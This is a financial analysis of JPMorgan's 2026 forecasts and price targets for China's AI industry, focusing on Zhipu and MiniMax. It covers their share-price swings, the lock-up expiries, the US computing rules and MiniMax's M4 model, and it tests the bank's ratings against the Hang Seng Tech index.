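On 24 September JPMorgan published its first forecast for the whole of China's AI industry, from chips to applications. It expected operating profit (profit before interest and tax) to total $544 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to 格隆汇's *大行评级丨小摩：予中国AI价值链行业建设性看法，首选阿里、腾讯及智谱* (2026). Yearly profit would rise from $27 billion to $243 billion over that period. Steady growth of 73% a year between those two figures gives a five-year total of $538 billion, close to JPMorgan's figure.

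JPMorgan expected models and applications to earn about $181 billion, a third of the total, and to supply almost two-thirds of the growth in profit, or about $144 billion. Most of the $181 billion would have to come in 2030. If models and applications break even in 2026, they would earn $144 billion in 2030 and only $37 billion in the previous four years combined. If they lose $20 billion in 2026, they would still earn about two-thirds of the $181 billion in 2030. A one-year delay would therefore remove most of the profit JPMorgan expected from them by 2030.

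The bank also expected demand for tokens to grow about 60-fold from 2026 to 2030, or roughly 180% a year, with businesses using 69% of them by 2030. It forecast that revenue would grow 26.9-fold for models and applications, 12.5-fold for cloud and 1.8-fold for hardware. These forecasts imply that revenue per token from models and applications will fall about 55% by 2030.

Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman, predicted on the August results call that the price of any given level of intelligence would keep falling, but that developers could still charge more for models able to do new kinds of work. A developer that relies on those higher prices has to keep releasing such models, because other models eventually match each one's abilities.

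The September forecast is consistent with JPMorgan's February view that platform companies would earn the most. It divides profit by type of business rather than by company, and Tencent and Alibaba will earn part of the third that goes to models and applications. Alibaba also sells cloud computing and designs chips, so it could also earn part of the other two-thirds. JPMorgan's top picks were Alibaba and Tencent, which it had also singled out in February, and Zhipu.

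The forecast puts independent developers in a somewhat better position than the February argument did. Tencent's main advantage is its access to consumers, who would use only 31% of tokens in 2030. Businesses choose suppliers more on quality and price, and an independent developer can sell to them without an app like WeChat.

Zhipu would still need only a small share of the industry's profit to justify JPMorgan's August target. The target implied that Zhipu would earn about HK$74 billion ($9.5 billion) in 2030, about 4% of the profit the bank forecast for the industry and 7–8% of the profit it forecast for models and applications.

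## How the shares and other banks' views moved up to December 2026

In August, JPMorgan set a target of HK$1,800 for Zhipu's shares by December 2026. They closed at HK$347.40 on 27 November (Faisal, 2026, *Hong Kong AI Stocks Roar Back*), less than a fifth of that target. MiniMax closed at about HK$155 on 4 December, against a target of HK$260. Both companies had sold far more than JPMorgan forecast in February, so disappointing sales can't explain the fall.

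### JPMorgan's targets beside the share prices

Where the table has a date in brackets, the price is the nearest known one rather than that day's. A dash marks a missing price. All amounts are in Hong Kong dollars.

| JPMorgan's view | Zhipu target | Zhipu price | MiniMax target | MiniMax price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February: both overweight | 400 | About 300 (10 February) | 700 | About 515 (10 February) |
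| Late March: both overweight | 800 | – | 1,100 | 1,330 (March high) |
| Before 12 June: both overweight | 950 | About 2,000 (29 May) | 1,100 | About 840 (29 May) |
| 12 June: MiniMax cut to neutral | 1,400 | 1,097 | 400 | 396 |
| Week of 15 June | 1,800 | About 2,090 (end of week) | 400 | About 425 (15 June) |
| Early July | 2,000 | – | 300 | – |
| July to mid-August: targets cut | Below 1,800 | 1,588 (July share sale) | Below 260 | – |
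| 16 August: targets raised | 1,800 | – | 260 | – |
| 4 November: Zhipu first choice | No new target reported | 347.40 (27 November) | No new target reported | 87.40 (25 November) |

JPMorgan must have cut its targets for both companies between early July and mid-August, by more than 10% for Zhipu and more than 13% for MiniMax. Wallstreetcn describes the bank as raising both targets in mid-August, yet the new targets were below those of early July.

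MiniMax's February price comes from Deep News, which put the HK$700 target about 36% above the market price. Zhipu's February price is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Zhipu's shares reached HK$492 on 13 February, up 22% that day and about 120% that week, which implies closing prices of about HK$224 on 6 February and HK$403 on 12 February. HK$300 is roughly halfway between those two prices.

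Neither company appears to have split its shares, so the prices are comparable over time. However, Zhipu's July share sale increased its share count by 4.4%, and MiniMax's sale increased its count by about 11%, not counting any shares issued if MiniMax's convertible bonds convert. The same price target therefore implied a slightly higher company value in August than in June.

JPMorgan's price targets mostly followed the market. The bank raised its target for Zhipu fivefold between February and July, while the shares rose even faster, and began cutting it once they fell. In late June it still rated Zhipu overweight, although the shares were trading well above its target.

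### From the February rise to a trillion Hong Kong dollars

On 10 February, when news of JPMorgan's report spread, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 24% and MiniMax's 11%, according to Stock News. It is hard to say how much of the following rally the bank caused, because Zhipu released GLM-5 the next day and then raised its prices. MiniMax gained another 25% on 16 February, which Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026) attributes to growing confidence in Chinese AI start-ups. MiniMax's shares peaked in March at HK$1,330, eight times the offer price.

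Zhipu's shares kept rising until June. On 22 June they climbed as much as 42%, to HK$2,980, before closing at HK$2,410, up 15%. In *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*, Chang and Feng connect the rise to GLM-5.2, which ranked second in the world on Code Arena's web development list, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also mention JPMorgan's note from the previous week, in which the bank now expected Zhipu's revenue to grow by more than 534% in 2026 and its first profit to come in 2028, a year earlier than it had forecast in February.

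At that day's close Zhipu was worth about HK$1.07 trillion, or roughly 200 times JPMorgan's forecast of its 2026 revenue. By 27 November it was worth about HK$162 billion, or 30 times the same forecast. Analysts hadn't lowered their revenue estimates in between. In August they expected about RMB 5 billion for the year, slightly more than JPMorgan's June figure. Nearly all of the 86% fall therefore came from investors paying less for each yuan of expected sales.

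### Few shares to trade, then many more

Few Zhipu shares were available to buy in the first half of the year. The company had sold about 43 million in January, including the over-allotment, but cornerstone investors held 25.68 million of those and could not sell them for six months. That left roughly 17 million shares, about 4% of the company, free to trade. At the close on 22 June those shares were worth about HK$42 billion, and the same share price valued the whole company at more than HK$1 trillion. With so few shares trading, a modest amount of buying or selling can move the price a long way.

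The restrictions ended on 7 July for Zhipu and 8 July for MiniMax. According to Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, the shares released were worth HK$90 billion. The releases covered 150 million of MiniMax's 314 million shares and under 6% of Zhipu's. Stevan Tam of the broker Fulbright Financial expected early investors to take profits and thought that large sales of new shares could add to the pressure.

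Yet Zhipu fell more just beforehand, losing 14.6% on 6 July while MiniMax lost 3.3%. One likely reason is that Zhipu's release, though a small part of the company, was about one and a half times the number of shares that had been trading freely. MiniMax's price had also halved in June, so its investors had probably already prepared for the date.

Both companies then sold new shares, as Tam had feared. Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion at HK$1,588 a share. Buyers in that sale had lost 78% of their money by 27 November. The sale was a good deal for existing shareholders, because the company issued just over 4% of its shares and raised about a fifth of its late-November market value. MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion in July, part of it through convertible bonds, which it will have to repay unless the holders convert them into shares.

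Both companies may also issue shares on the mainland. MiniMax signed an agreement on 29 May to prepare for a listing there, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. Zhipu had already begun preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. A mainland listing would give each company access to more investors and more money for computing, but would also spread future profits over more shares. MiniMax's share price fell 53% in the two weeks after the agreement, while investors were also reacting to M3 and the approaching end of the selling restrictions.

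Many mainland investors could buy the Hong Kong shares through a trading link between the exchanges. In three trading days up to 18 November, they bought HK$596 million more of MiniMax than they sold, but the price fell by a fifth, according to figures on the page of the Securities Times (证券时报) article *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*.

### The autumn fall

Most Chinese technology shares fell in the second half of the year. Faisal reports that Hong Kong and mainland technology indices lost about $1.7 trillion in value after the end of June. For MiniMax, 证券时报 lists four further causes:

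- the release of restricted shares
- larger losses
- tougher competition
- pressure on the supply of computing power

By 22 October MiniMax was trading below its offer price of HK$165. On 25 November it fell 13.8% to close at HK$87.40, its lowest since listing and 93% below the March peak.

Computing supply became a bigger worry on 19 November, when new American rules took effect. Data centres outside China now need a licence to supply advanced computing to Chinese companies. Faisal reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Yan Junjie told MiniMax's staff that the company would move faster to Huawei and Alibaba chips. The rules threaten revenue as well as research, because a developer without enough chips has to turn customers away.

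Then on 27 November Zhipu rose 18.6% and MiniMax 17.2% after China's cabinet, the State Council, promised more support for the capital markets. The Hang Seng Tech index, which follows 30 large technology companies in Hong Kong, gained 6.45%. The promise was enough to lift both developers' shares, and MiniMax rose despite a Caixin report that day that Apple had removed one of its chat apps from the App Store over "pornographic content".

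### How other banks saw the two companies

Goldman Sachs began covering MiniMax on 23 February with a neutral rating and a target of HK$1,018. According to Wallstreetcn, Goldman praised MiniMax's foreign sales, its range of text, video and audio models, and its low costs, with API prices about 8% of those of leading foreign models. It expected revenue of $980 million in 2027, including $379 million from the API and $311 million from Hailuo. The neutral rating was therefore mainly a judgement about the share price, which had risen a great deal in two weeks.

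In July Goldman rated MiniMax a buy and Zhipu neutral, the reverse of JPMorgan's ranking. By June MiniMax's shares had fallen almost to HK$380, Goldman's pessimistic estimate of their value, while Zhipu's had risen about twentyfold since listing. Goldman could therefore have preferred MiniMax's shares even if it agreed with JPMorgan about the companies' models.

Goldman's ranking probably did better over the following months. Zhipu fell 78% from its July sale price to 27 November. If Zhipu's shares cost at least HK$1,588 on 7 July, Chan's total of HK$90 billion implies that MiniMax's cost at most about HK$330, so MiniMax fell by at most about 67% to reach HK$110.10 on 27 November. MiniMax then rose much more than Zhipu in early December.

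Bank of America began covering Zhipu and MiniMax on 15 June, rating both a buy. According to a summary by the trading platform Moomoo, the bank reasoned that a "two-speed structure" was emerging in the global AI market. Zhipu closed at HK$1,457 that day and MiniMax at about HK$425, and both shares later fell very sharply. Morgan Stanley valued MiniMax at HK$930 a share in its main case and HK$300 in its pessimistic case.

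MiniMax's share price on 4 December was about half of Morgan Stanley's pessimistic value and 59% below Goldman's. Both banks based their pessimistic cases on weaker growth. MiniMax's revenue instead grew quickly in 2026, but the multiple investors would pay for it collapsed.

Goldman gave its neutral rating in February, weeks after helping to coordinate MiniMax's share offering, which weakens the argument that such work guarantees a favourable opinion.

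The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) was more sceptical in August, because Zhipu's research spending had grown by much more than its gross profit. This is a strong argument against a price of 200 times sales, which leaves no room for research to stay this expensive. The argument is weaker at 30 times sales, though even that price is too high for a company that never covers its research costs.

### JPMorgan's note of 4 November

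JPMorgan thought investors had become too pessimistic about Chinese model developers and named Zhipu its first choice among them. It also admitted demand outside coding was arriving later than it had expected.

JPMorgan compared models to a company's next generation of workers, and developers to the schools that train them. According to 智通财经's account of the argument, employers hire only people who can do the job, so demand for AI rises in steps as models become good enough for each kind of work. They became good enough for coding in late 2025. The bank thought China was at least six months behind the United States and would follow it into wider office work.

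For example, an accounting firm may have no use for a model that makes a serious mistake in one set of accounts out of ten, because someone would have to check them all. If the model made one mistake in a thousand, the firm might use it for most of its clients. As the model improved from the first rate to the second, it would bring in little revenue, and then a lot at once. Slow growth outside coding could therefore still be followed by a large market. The forecast is also hard to test, because for a while a delayed market looks the same as one that never arrives.

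JPMorgan also argued that AI can become a commodity while the best developers keep pricing power. A developer can charge more for its newest model, sell a cheap one to customers who care mostly about price, and reduce its computing costs. Zhipu fits this description well, with GLM-5.3 and the much cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash. The bank noted that Zhipu had raised its forecast of its own results and was releasing a new model every two or three months.

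Investors were slow to accept the note's view. Zhipu and MiniMax shares both fell by around 10% in early trading on 16 November and again on 20 November, and MiniMax reached its low three weeks after the note.

JPMorgan expected that in November Zhipu would release GLM-5.5 or GLM-6 and MiniMax would release M3 Pro. It said it might take a more positive view of MiniMax if customers liked M3 Pro and paid frontier prices for it.

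MiniMax apparently released no model called M3 Pro. It released a cheap model, M3.1 Flash, on 19 October and its next flagship, M4, on the evening of 3 December. There is little sign that Zhipu had released GLM-5.5 or GLM-6 by then. Faisal (2026), in *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips*, cites a Jefferies analyst who placed M4 among China's top models alongside Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Faisal mentions no GLM model. Zhipu's next flagship was therefore probably late, although one analyst's list is weak evidence.

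### M4 and the jump of 4 December

MiniMax's shares rose almost 48% in early trading on 4 December and closed up just over 17%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026). M4 was almost certainly the cause. The Hang Seng Tech index fell 1.38% that day, so the wider market didn't lift the shares. Zhipu rose more than 19% in the morning but kept only about 2% of it, 证券时报 reported, which suggests that investors were briefly enthusiastic about all model developers, then only about MiniMax.

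Some investors had acted before the official release. On the afternoon of 3 December, 马 (2026) reported in *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* that MiniMax's shares had gained over 19% that day. Faisal says that demonstrations of the model were circulating online.

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3, and uses 66 billion of them for each token. In MiniMax's own tests, it scored highest among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 measures but remained behind the best closed models from abroad, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). MiniMax planned to publish the weights within weeks, after safety tests.

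The chips probably mattered to investors as much as the scores. MiniMax had adapted M4 to run on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, two weeks after the American rules took effect. A model normally stores intermediate results for every token it has read, to avoid recalculating them. In long tasks these results fill the chip's fastest memory, which limits how many customers the chip can serve at once. M4 stores about a quarter as much per token as M3 did and keeps most of it on ordinary solid-state drives.

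SemiAnalysis measured 1,589 output tokens per second from each Huawei chip running M4, with each user served at 100 tokens per second. 证券时报 reports that this is about three times Kimi K3.1's output on Nvidia's GB300, even though the Huawei chip has half the fast memory and 13% of the computing power. The comparison uses two different models, so it is better evidence for MiniMax's design than for Huawei's chip. M4 might run even faster on the GB300.

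This progress covers only inference. MiniMax did not train M4 on Chinese chips (每日经济新闻, *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布*, 2026). The new rules could therefore still hold back its next model, even if it can serve customers with M4.

M4's price is the part most relevant to JPMorgan's rating. In China it costs 5 yuan per million new input tokens, 0.3 yuan for cached input and 20 yuan for output. On the bank's June assumptions the blended price is:

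- Average input price: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.24 yuan
- Blended price: (10 × 1.24 + 20) ÷ 11 ≈ 2.95 yuan

That is twice the price of M3 and about the 2.90 yuan that MiniMax had wanted for M3 before it halved the price in June. That attempt to charge more led to its downgrade, and MiniMax is now trying again with a much stronger model. JPMorgan's condition was that MiniMax keep a higher price for a full quarter, so it can't meet that condition before March 2027. On the bank's August assumptions, M4 still costs only about half as much as Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

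The trading on 4 December looked more like speculation than a considered revaluation. Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of MiniMax's shares that day, about a quarter of the company's market value. Those who bought near the day's high, at around HK$196, had lost a fifth of their money by the close.

### Measuring the ratings against the market

An overweight rating is a forecast that a share will beat an index. JPMorgan's definition uses the country index, but comparing the shares with the narrower Hang Seng Tech index removes more of the movement common to all Chinese technology shares. The Hang Seng Tech index closed at 3,469.14 on 4 December, 金融界 reported. Faisal's figure of a 38% fall for 2026 dates from the rebound of 27 November, and the comparison depends slightly on whether the figure includes that day's gain.

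| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | About HK$300 (10 February) | HK$347.40 (27 November) | About +16% |
| MiniMax | About HK$515 (10 February) | About HK$155 (4 December) | About −70% |
| Hang Seng Tech | Start of 2026 | 3,469.14 (4 December) | −37% to −41% |

Zhipu's February price is uncertain, so its return could be anywhere from −14% to +55%. Even at −14%, Zhipu would almost certainly have beaten the index. The index could have done better only if it had lost about a quarter of its value between New Year and 10 February.

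MiniMax trailed the index badly. It fell about 23% while JPMorgan rated it overweight and a further 61% after the downgrade to neutral, so even the neutral rating was too favourable. An investor who put equal amounts into Zhipu and MiniMax on 10 February would have lost about 27%, probably less than the index.

Comparing returns over the same period is a much better test than checking whether a share reached its target, because it removes most of the market's effect and counts later losses. Zhipu passed HK$400 within days of the February report and MiniMax passed HK$700 by March, so both calls succeeded by the target test, even though one of the shares later lost 70%. A very volatile share is likely to reach almost any nearby target at some point, and even a poorly chosen share may reach its target in a rising market.

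The result still depends heavily on the starting date. Zhipu beat the index from February, but an investor who bought at the close on 22 June, when JPMorgan also rated it overweight, had lost 86% by 27 November. The result of JPMorgan's June decision to prefer Zhipu to MiniMax depends just as heavily on the end date. From 12 June to 27 November, Zhipu fell 68% and MiniMax fell 72%, so JPMorgan's choice did slightly better. A week later, M4 had reduced MiniMax's loss to 61%, which was probably smaller than Zhipu's.

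Guessing would also produce one success and one failure half the time. Suppose a skilled analyst calls 55% of shares correctly and a guesser 50%. With n independent ratings, chance typically moves the success rate by about 0.5 ÷ √n. The gap of five percentage points is twice that size when n is 400. JPMorgan's two February ratings are fewer than two independent tests, because the same news about chips, competitors and Chinese markets often moved both shares together.
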